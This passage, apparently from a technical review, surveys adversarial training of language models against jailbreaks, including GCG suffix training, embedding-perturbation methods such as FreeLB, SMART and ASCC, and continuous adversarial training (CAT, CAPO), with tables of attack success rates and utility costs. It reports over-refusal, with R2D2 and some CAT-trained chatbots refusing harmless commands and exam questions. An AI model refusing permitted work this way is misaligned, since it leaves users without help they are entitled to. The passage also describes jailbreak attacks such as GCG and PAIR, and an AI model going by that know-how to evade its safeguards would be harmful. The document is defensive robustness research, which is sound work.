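| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 |

Training against suffixes therefore did little against attacks written in ordinary language. GCG still succeeded on 21% of requests that came with supporting text, and the model complied with 48% of these requests without any attack. *HarmBench* suggests training against several different attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines discrete attacks with perturbed embeddings and reports much better robustness than earlier methods.

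The effect on utility depends on how researchers measure it. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct, a comparable chatbot, scored 6.5. However, Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased more politely. It also answered harmful requests that were worded politely. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence as well as harmful content.

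Some benchmarks miss this problem because they leave out the formatting that marks text as a conversation, so a model that refuses nearly everything in a chat may still score well. With images, clean accuracy on ordinary test photographs measures this kind of damage directly.

### Training on short suffixes

Fu and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of a training-radius experiment, with suffix length in place of ε. They argue that training on suffixes whose length grows with √M is enough to defend against suffixes of about M tokens. An attack suffix four times as long would then require training suffixes only twice as long. They support this with a proof about a simplified model and experiments on five chatbots.

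The simplified model is a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear functions, and its task is linear regression.

1. Each prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input x of d numbers with an answer y = w·x. The weights w are hidden and differ between prompts.
2. The model reads the examples and predicts the answer for a new input.
3. The attacker appends M more examples and moves each of their inputs by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm.
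4. Training uses M_train extra examples, and testing uses M_test.

The attack in this model has two limits. The radius ε stands for the size of the vocabulary, which restricts what each token can be, and M stands for the suffix length. The proof assumes that ε grows in proportion to √d and that M is at most of the same order as N. Fu and colleagues couldn't solve the training problem exactly, so they analysed a simpler upper bound on its loss. For the model that minimises this bound, they proved that

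$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term is N² times the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. This ratio is about 0.55 both when training on 10 extra examples and testing on 30, and when training on 20 and testing on 120. As long as the training length grows in proportion to √M_test, longer attacks don't raise the bound.

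This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the bound stays constant but doesn't become small. If M_train grows with √M_test, the last term remains on the order of N². If training uses the full attack length M, the term falls to about N²/M². Longer training suffixes therefore still give a better bound, although an upper bound can't show how large the actual error is.

Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The test attack ran for 500 search rounds, compared with 150 in training, and counted as successful if any of ten answers was harmful. The table gives some of the GCG success rates, in percent.

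| Test suffix length | Mistral-7B, trained at 20 | Mistral-7B, trained at 30 | Llama-3-8B, trained at 20 | Llama-3-8B, trained at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 120 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The model trained on 20-token suffixes resisted 120-token suffixes about as well as short ones. With 100 requests, differences of a few points between cells may be due to chance. Across all five models and all the suffix attacks, training at 20 tokens reduced the attack success rate by at least 30%.

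Robustness on images does fade beyond the training radius, as Teymourian and colleagues found for the networks they tested. One plausible reason for the difference is that raising ε moves every pixel further than the network saw in training, whereas a longer suffix adds more tokens from the same vocabulary.

The test setup may also explain part of the difference. Fu and colleagues gave every suffix 500 search rounds, which is 100 rounds per token for a 5-token suffix but only about four for a 120-token one. With more rounds, the longer suffixes might have been much stronger attacks. A fairer test would increase the number of rounds with suffix length.

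The experiments give little direct support for the square root itself. Fu and colleagues calculated √M_test / M_train for all 48 combinations of training and test length, and it correlated with GCG's success rate on every model, with coefficients above 0.7. However, much of the variation in this ratio comes from the training length, which ranged over a factor of ten, while √M_test ranged over a factor of about five. M_test / M_train might correlate nearly as well.

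The correlation was also less consistent for attacks that the models hadn't trained against. With BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, it was 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.26 for Llama-3-8B, which was not statistically significant. For two other suffix attacks, the correlation often couldn't be measured because training had reduced their success to almost zero.

Suffix length didn't act as a radius for attacks without a suffix, such as PAIR. Adversarial training lowered PAIR's success rate, but training on longer suffixes didn't lower it further. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 71%, 25% and 26%.

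Longer suffixes take more compute because the model processes more tokens for every candidate. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. Shortening the suffixes from 50 tokens to 20 saved about a third of the time, and shortening them to 5 saved only half.

All the trained chatbots lost some utility, but they still won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as judged by another language model.

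### Raising the number of search rounds during training

A fixed number of search rounds becomes less effective as the model improves. Howe and colleagues found that late in training, a model became extremely robust to attacks of a fixed strength and the search had difficulty finding any that succeeded, so they steadily increased the number of rounds from 8 to 64. Curriculum adversarial training on images increases the number of PGD steps for a similar reason.

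They trained text classifiers built from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Each training cycle began by running GCG attacks on 200 examples and adding the results to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean. Sampling from the pool favored recent attacks and those with a high loss. R2D2 keeps improving its old attacks, but this method reuses them unchanged.

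The search still takes nearly all of the compute. Counting passes as before, one cycle's attacks take roughly 70 times as much compute as its training when the search runs for 8 rounds, and 550 times as much when it runs for 64. The true figures are probably lower, because the attack can reuse the model's stored computations on the unchanged text before the suffix. This saving doesn't apply to attacks at the start of the prompt, and Howe and colleagues ran those with only one random seed because they take so much compute.

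On several tasks, five cycles of training reduced the success rate of GCG from above 90% to below 20%, although the test used 128 search rounds, twice the maximum in training. Further training brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) trained a text classifier through 100 rounds of attack and defence, and the classifier's accuracy under attack rose throughout. The best version of the classifier, trained only on attacked text, reached 83% accuracy on clean text and 48% under attack.

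These results don't show how many search rounds training needs, because Howe and colleagues did not report a comparison of models that differed only in the number of training rounds. Robey and colleagues made that kind of comparison for PGD steps on images. The closest comparison in Howe and colleagues' work uses a much weaker attack, which tries random suffixes without using gradients. Training against it reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on small models from above 95% to a little more than two thirds, and large models improved even less. This resembles FGSM training, where training against a weak attack gives little protection against a strong one.

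### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

Attacks succeed more often as their compute grows. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success follow a power law,

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants fitted to each model. If a were 1, for example, an attack that succeeded 2% of the time would succeed about 17% of the time with ten times the compute. Adversarial training makes the attacker pay more. On the spam task, a small amount of training, worth 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain the model, cut the success rate of an attack of fixed compute from 50% to under 10%.

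The attacker still gains more from additional compute. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when they doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep its success rate at 2% by less than doubling its own. Larger models needed fewer training cycles but more total compute to reach the same robustness. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually take less compute than attack if that trend continued far enough.

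Model size alone is a weak defence. Without adversarial training, larger Pythia models were much more robust on movie reviews, but on spam one model was less robust than another one-fiftieth its size. *HarmBench* found no relationship between size and robustness within six families of chatbots. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that attacking larger Qwen2.5 chatbots, in a range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, took more compute, but their robustness did not increase as much.

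Repeated training can also make the attacks stop working on the training requests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) trains chatbots in several iterations on pools of discrete attacks. It stopped training one model when all 227,944 attack attempts on the training requests failed, which left nothing to train on. The model could still be vulnerable to a stronger search or to different requests, and the paper measures robustness separately on 100 requests from another benchmark.

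## Embedding perturbations in text classifiers, where small radii can raise clean accuracy

Researchers trained text classifiers on perturbed embeddings years before they tried the method on chatbots, at first to raise accuracy on ordinary text. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) proposed the method only for this purpose, not as a defense, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach a model's embedding layer.

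### One step on the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues' classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time.

1. Look up the embedding of every word in the text and join them into one long vector s.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to s.
3. Move s a distance ε in the direction of g, which gives s + εg/‖g‖₂.
4. Update the weights using the clean loss plus the loss at the perturbed vector.

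This is the ℓ2 version of FGSM, and it takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. The radius ε applies to the whole text, so a longer text allows less change per word.

Pixel values have a fixed range, but a language model learns its own embeddings, so it could make any fixed radius harmless by enlarging them. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by 10 and divided the weights that read the embeddings by 10. Predictions on ordinary text would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 would have only a tenth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embedding v of each word k:

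$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean E(v) and variance Var(v) are computed over the whole vocabulary, weighted by word frequency. After normalization, each number in an embedding has a variance of 1. With 256 numbers per word, a typical embedding has a length of about 16, and the vector for an average IMDB film review of 239 words has a length of about 247. A radius of 5.0, which worked well in the experiments, is about 2% of the review vector's length.

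On IMDB, adversarial training lowered the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations on the same labelled reviews lowered it only to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues also tried virtual adversarial training. Its KL penalty, like the one in TRADES, needs no labels, so they could add 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and the error fell to 5.91%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a small set of one-sentence reviews, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on the few labelled examples.

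Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. In the ordinary classifier, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", because the two appear in similar contexts, but after adversarial training it was the 19th-closest. Training pushed the words apart because a small step from "good" to "bad" would reverse a review's meaning.

### FreeLB and SMART

By 2019, researchers usually built text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained transformer such as BERT, which means continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added a multi-step attack to fine-tuning. The attack starts from a small random perturbation and repeats the following steps K times.

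1. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives gradients for both the weights and the embeddings.
2. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
3. Move the perturbation a distance α along the embedding gradient, and shrink it if it is longer than ε.

FreeLB updates the weights only once, after all K passes, using the accumulated gradient, whereas free adversarial training for images updates them after every step. FreeLB in effect trains on K versions of each text, from the random start to the perturbation after K − 1 steps, and never uses the perturbation from the Kth step.

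FreeLB also uses the same dropout pattern for all attack steps. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so each step would otherwise target a slightly different network. On RTE, a small task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the same pattern gave 88.13% accuracy, compared with 87.14% for a new pattern at each step.

Zhu and colleagues didn't normalise the embeddings. Fine-tuning is short and starts from pretrained embeddings, which probably leaves little time for their norms to grow. For most tasks, Zhu and colleagues used two or three attack steps and an ℓ2 radius between 0.15 and 0.6 for the whole text. On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven larger RoBERTa models scored 88.8 with FreeLB and 88.5 without it.

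*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a penalty much like that of TRADES, but measures the KL divergence in both directions. Another penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's earlier weights. The attack takes one step within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00001. The step size is 100 times the radius, so almost every perturbation value with a noticeable gradient ends up at plus or minus the radius.

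The table compares the three methods. The compute figures come from counting passes, and for SMART they leave out the penalty on earlier weights. MNLI is a larger version of the RTE task. The two MNLI rows use different evaluation sets.

| Method | Radius | Attack steps | Clean accuracy, % | Compute, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | 5.0 (ℓ2, normalised embeddings) | 1 | IMDB: 92.6 to 93.8 | about 2 |
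| FreeLB, BERT-base | 0.15 to 0.6 (ℓ2) | 2 or 3 | MNLI: 84.6 to 85.7 | 2 to 3 |
| SMART, BERT-base | 0.00001 (ℓ∞) | 1 | MNLI: 84.5 to 85.6 | about 2 |

### Why clean accuracy rose

Zhu and colleagues contrasted their results with those for images, where adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. The size of the perturbations explains part of the difference. For a 30-token sentence in BERT-base, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, SMART's radius allows an ℓ2 length of at most about 0.0015, a hundredth of FreeLB's smallest usual radius. Perturbations this small are unlikely to turn one word into another, so the original label stays correct. In image training, perturbations of up to 8/255 can change what the image shows.

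Clean accuracy also tends to rise more when labelled data is scarce. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy by 7.7 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, but by only 1.1 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST only when training images were scarce. A large pretrained model easily overfits a small dataset, and penalising sensitivity to tiny input changes reduces that overfitting.

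If this explanation is right, other ways of smoothing the model should also help, and they often do. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty from SMART, accuracy on RTE fell only from 71.2% to 70.8%. Removing the other penalty instead left it at 71.2%, so either penalty alone gave nearly all of the gain. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) replaced the attack with random noise and matched or beat FreeLB and SMART on many tasks, at about 1.3 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. Miyato and colleagues had found that random noise helped much less than an attack, but they used an LSTM, which is a very different model.

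*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) adds a one-step ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.0001 to fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of a model's weights. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry in which FreeLB and a simpler KL penalty gave identical scores. The team dropped FreeLB after switching to a larger model because its repeated passes took too much compute.

Small radii can help outside text too. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that a well-chosen radius improved results on unperturbed recordings for two kinds of network, so the discreteness of text can't fully explain the gains.

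### Larger radii against word substitution

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether embedding perturbations also protect against attacks on the text itself. They fine-tuned BERT with eleven defences on IMDB film reviews and on AG News, a set of short news articles in four categories. The attacks replaced words with likely synonyms, chosen from at most 50 candidates per word. They could change up to 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and the altered text had to score as close in meaning to the original. The researchers measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts.

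The first experiment varied the radius, apparently on AG News. The table gives accuracies in percent under two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT itself to propose replacements. Without adversarial training, BERT had an accuracy of 94.5% on clean text, 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
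|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Li and colleagues concluded that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise with the radius. The PGD results mostly support this, but FreeLB's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points between radii of 0.1 and 1, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack didn't rise steadily. With 1,000 texts, each accuracy under attack has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences may be noise. The gain of 15 to 23 points under TextFooler is clear, and clean accuracy stayed above that of ordinary BERT.

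A radius of 1 gave the same results as no limit because the perturbations never grew that large. Without a limit, the number of steps in effect sets the radius. Li and colleagues removed the limit from FreeLB, called this version FreeLB++, and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30. Between those points, more steps gave more robustness and less clean accuracy, as they do for images. Beyond 30 steps, both declined. Separating the effect of a better search from that of a larger radius would require an experiment with a fixed radius.

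The full comparison used 30 attack steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so each weight update took about 30 and 10 times as many passes, respectively, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
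| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ was much more robust in three of the four tests, with no loss of clean accuracy. But part of its lead may come from a weak baseline. Li and colleagues give FreeLB's usual radius as 0.01, but Zhu and colleagues had used 0.15 to 0.6 for most tasks. In the radius experiment, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was already 36.1% at a radius of 0.1. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline with Zhu and colleagues' radii and three steps, so it probably understates how much robustness embedding perturbations can give.

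A setting that helps against one attack can hurt against another. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) found that a larger step size raised accuracy under TextFooler but lowered it under two other attacks. *SemRoDe* (2024) suggests why adding attack steps in training eventually stops helping. After enough steps, FreeLB++ pushes an embedding so close to a neighbouring token that it in effect becomes a different word, which may not be a synonym.

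Text attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is, much as gradient masking does for images. They choose replacements based on how the model's confidence changes, and an extremely confident model's confidence barely changes. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that this apparent robustness largely disappeared once the attacker rescaled the model's confidence. Li and colleagues don't report such a check for FreeLB++, so its lead could be smaller under a better attack.

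### Regions built from synonyms

A ball around a word's embedding doesn't depend on which words are its synonyms. An alternative is the convex hull of the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. Suppose a word lies at (0, 0) and its two synonyms at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull is a triangle with an area of 0.5, the smallest box around the three points has an area of 1, and a circle centered on the word that reaches both synonyms has an area of 3.14. The extra space grows quickly with more dimensions, and training on it makes the model resist changes that no attacker could make.

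*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used this region in a method called ASCC. Its attack adjusts the weights of the average over ten steps, with a penalty that favours averages dominated by one word, since real text can't contain a blend of words. The region grows with the embeddings, so the model can't weaken the attack by enlarging them, but it can do so by bringing synonyms closer together, which is what the training should achieve.

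The table shows results, in percent, for an LSTM on IMDB. Both attacks swap words for synonyms, and the defence used the same synonym list as the attacks.

| Region used in training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

The hull was the most robust region and reduced clean accuracy less than the box, although the box method also trained on guaranteed bounds instead of attacks. With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. The trade-off seen with images therefore also appears in text when training has to withstand strong attacks. At these accuracies, ASCC classifies more texts correctly overall if an attacker perturbs more than about 21% of them.

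*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) enlarges the hull of each word's synonyms by adding the synonyms of those synonyms. Its method, DNE, trains from a random starting point in the enlarged hull and then takes gradient steps. At test time, it combines the predictions from several random points around each word. The weight on the added words works somewhat like a radius. In one series, raising it from 0.02 to 0.5 increased accuracy under a genetic attack from 68.2% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. Without the enlarged hull, accuracy under that attack fell by 45 points. An attacker's replacement word has its own synonyms, so the test-time points around it can lie outside the original hull. The enlarged hull covers those points, much as an image training radius above the evaluation radius covers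 a larger region.

These advantages depend heavily on knowing the attacker's synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave the defences a different list, ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell from 39.0% to 28.2%, and DNE's fell from 44.9% to 28.7%. FreeLB++ reached 51.5% without any list. A ball is a crude region, but using one doesn't require guessing which words an attacker will use. The ball did poorly in Dong and colleagues' test, but that doesn't contradict this, because they used an older type of model and a defence that already had the attacker's list.

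### From classifiers to generative models

Training on embeddings that match no text can still protect against changes to real text, which is the most useful finding for today's generative models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found this protection in newer models too, including reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. A larger embedding radius generally made the models more robust to word swaps, though training on discrete attacks usually worked better. The larger radius also often improved ordinary performance, but it didn't reliably help against attackers who inserted new content.

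A jailbreak can add a long suffix or rewrite the whole request, whereas the BERT experiments allowed only limited word swaps that kept the text's meaning. FreeLB++'s results therefore don't predict how well a chatbot would resist jailbreaks. Clean accuracy also measures less than a chatbot's overall usefulness. BERT's accuracy rose on the task it was learning from a limited set of labelled examples, but safety training can make a chatbot worse at tasks that the training data doesn't include. It can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, as happened with R2D2, which is a failure a news classifier can't have.

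The radii don't transfer between models either. A radius of 0.1 may be large for one model and negligible for another whose embeddings have ten times the norm, so a chatbot's radius has to be set relative to the norm of its own embeddings.

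## Continuous adversarial training of large language models

Continuous adversarial training teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, even under attack, by perturbing their input embeddings during training. A deployed chatbot receives only text, so the method is useful only if resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over to jailbreaks made of real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this transfer on five chatbots: Gemma 2B, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B.

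### A ball around every token

The attack may move the embedding of each token in a harmful request by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm, regardless of the request's length. FreeLB instead sets one radius for the whole text.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, although their appendix lists 0.3 for some runs on the last two. If embeddings have length 10, a fraction of 0.05 gives a radius of 0.5, while two embeddings at right angles are about 14 apart. The attack therefore stays far closer to the original token than to an unrelated one.

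The attack runs ten steps of PGD. Each step moves every number in the request's embeddings by a step size α in the direction that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely, then shrinks any token's perturbation that is larger than ε. Like GCG, the attack aims for a particular reply, whereas the usual image attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

The ten steps may not always reach the edge of the ball. For Mistral-7B, α was 0.0001 and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so one step moves an embedding at most 0.0064 and ten steps move it at most 0.064. If α is an absolute length, the attack can reach a relative radius of 0.05 only if the average embedding is shorter than about 1.3.

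### The CAT and CAPO losses

Xhonneux and colleagues trained on the perturbed requests with two different losses. CAT combines three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here f gives the probability of a reply, x + δ is the perturbed request, y is a refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that") and ŷ is the harmful reply. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third is an ordinary training loss on a harmless conversation, with request x_u and reply y_u. Harmless conversations make up seven of every eight training examples.

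The second term can fall without limit, because the log-probability of the harmful reply can always drop further. In early experiments, this term tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore added a cutoff, usually −5, below which further decreases have almost no effect on the loss.

CAPO needs no harmless conversations, because it compares the model with a copy of itself from before training. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training a model to prefer one reply over another, and minimises

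$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

The first logarithm measures how strongly the trained model prefers the refusal under attack, and the second measures how strongly the original model (θ₀) preferred it without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's must grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.05, the target is 10, a factor of about 22,000. The loss also rises if h overshoots the target, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

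The original model receives the request without the perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with a related method became unstable when the original model received the perturbed request too.

### Compute

A ten-step embedding attack takes 20 passes through the model, while an R2D2 attack takes 2,570. The table gives the totals Xhonneux and colleagues calculated for whole training runs.

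| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Attacked examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

The paper's headline figure of 299 times less compute than R2D2 is for CAPO. For CAT the ratio is about 708, because CAT attacks only eight of the 64 examples in each batch. With the lower estimates of R2D2's compute, which assume 500 weight updates instead of 2,000, CAT needs between about 44 and 350 times less compute.

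Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained Vicuna-7B with CAT in about 16 minutes. Fu and colleagues needed 13.8 hours to train the same model on 20-token GCG suffixes, though the hardware may have differed.

Attack steps still account for much of the compute. In CAPO, they take 640 of the 768 pairs of forward and backward passes in each update. With one attack step instead of ten, an update would take 192 pairs, a quarter as many. The same change would save CAT only about half of its passes, because it doesn't attack the harmless conversations that make up most of its examples.

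### Transfer to text attacks

Training on perturbed embeddings made the chatbots much harder to attack with text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. The table gives MMLU scores and attack success rates in percent. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
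|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 5.76 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |

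GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model. PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral-7B and as often as before on Phi-3-Mini with CAT. Even so, the embedding attack can generalise better than training on suffixes. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 60% of the time after R2D2. (The paper's text gives 40% for R2D2.)

The attack during training was essential. When the team fine-tuned Gemma with the same preference loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. The team also checked for gradient masking by attacking the embeddings with no radius limit. This attack broke every model, so the gradients could still guide it to harmful replies.

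Results vary considerably between tests and training runs. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, measured a GCG success rate of 15% on the publicly released Zephyr model trained with CAT, and 22.5% on one they retrained with the public code. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 5% for their own model. A difference of about ten points between two models may therefore come from the test setup or from chance.

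Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. They suggest that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, could replace GCG in evaluations. The reported figures imply a sample of only four models, because the p-value of a correlation r across four points is exactly 1 − r, and 0.0075 corresponds to r = 0.9925. With five models the p-value would be about 0.002 or less, and with three it would be above 0.06. All four models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the correlation shows that the two losses rise together as that method gets stronger, but not that the embedding attack can rank models trained in different ways.

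### Utility with and without the chat template

The MMLU scores in the table fell by less than four points, but standard MMLU leaves out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation, so it can miss over-refusal like R2D2's. ARC, another common benchmark, compares the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so the model cannot refuse.

Xhonneux and colleagues measured the problem with 40 harmless commands written in the style of the harmful training requests. They also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, and used the template for both sets.

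| Model | MMLU without template, % | Harmless commands answered, % | MMLU questions refused with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 308 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 56.7 | 99 | 217 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3 | 65 | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 90 | 2 |

R2D2 scored higher on MMLU than the original Zephyr but refused more than half of the harmless commands. Zephyr trained with CAT refused far fewer, but Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT refused about a third.

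Tests of open-ended conversation also show a larger loss than MMLU does. CAT lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 0.6 points out of 100 and its MT-Bench score from 5.76 to 4.64 out of ten. Fu and Wang trained six chatbots with CAT and compared their answers with Davinci003's, correcting for length. The table gives some of the win rates against Davinci003 and GCG success rates, in percent.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after CAT | GCG before | GCG after CAT |
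|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 |

Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 and ten steps on every model, apparently without adjusting the radius to the size of each model's embeddings. Mistral-7B became far worse than Davinci003 at ordinary requests, while Qwen2.5-7B stayed well ahead of Davinci003. The same radius may have been a larger perturbation relative to Mistral's embeddings than to Qwen's, which could explain part of the difference.

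### Changing the radius

Larger embedding radii make language models more robust and less capable. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, using radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 and values of β from 0 to 0.5. They measured robustness by the loss GCG reached when trying to elicit a harmful reply, so a higher loss means a more robust model. The models ranged from highly robust but useless to slightly more capable but less robust than the original Gemma.

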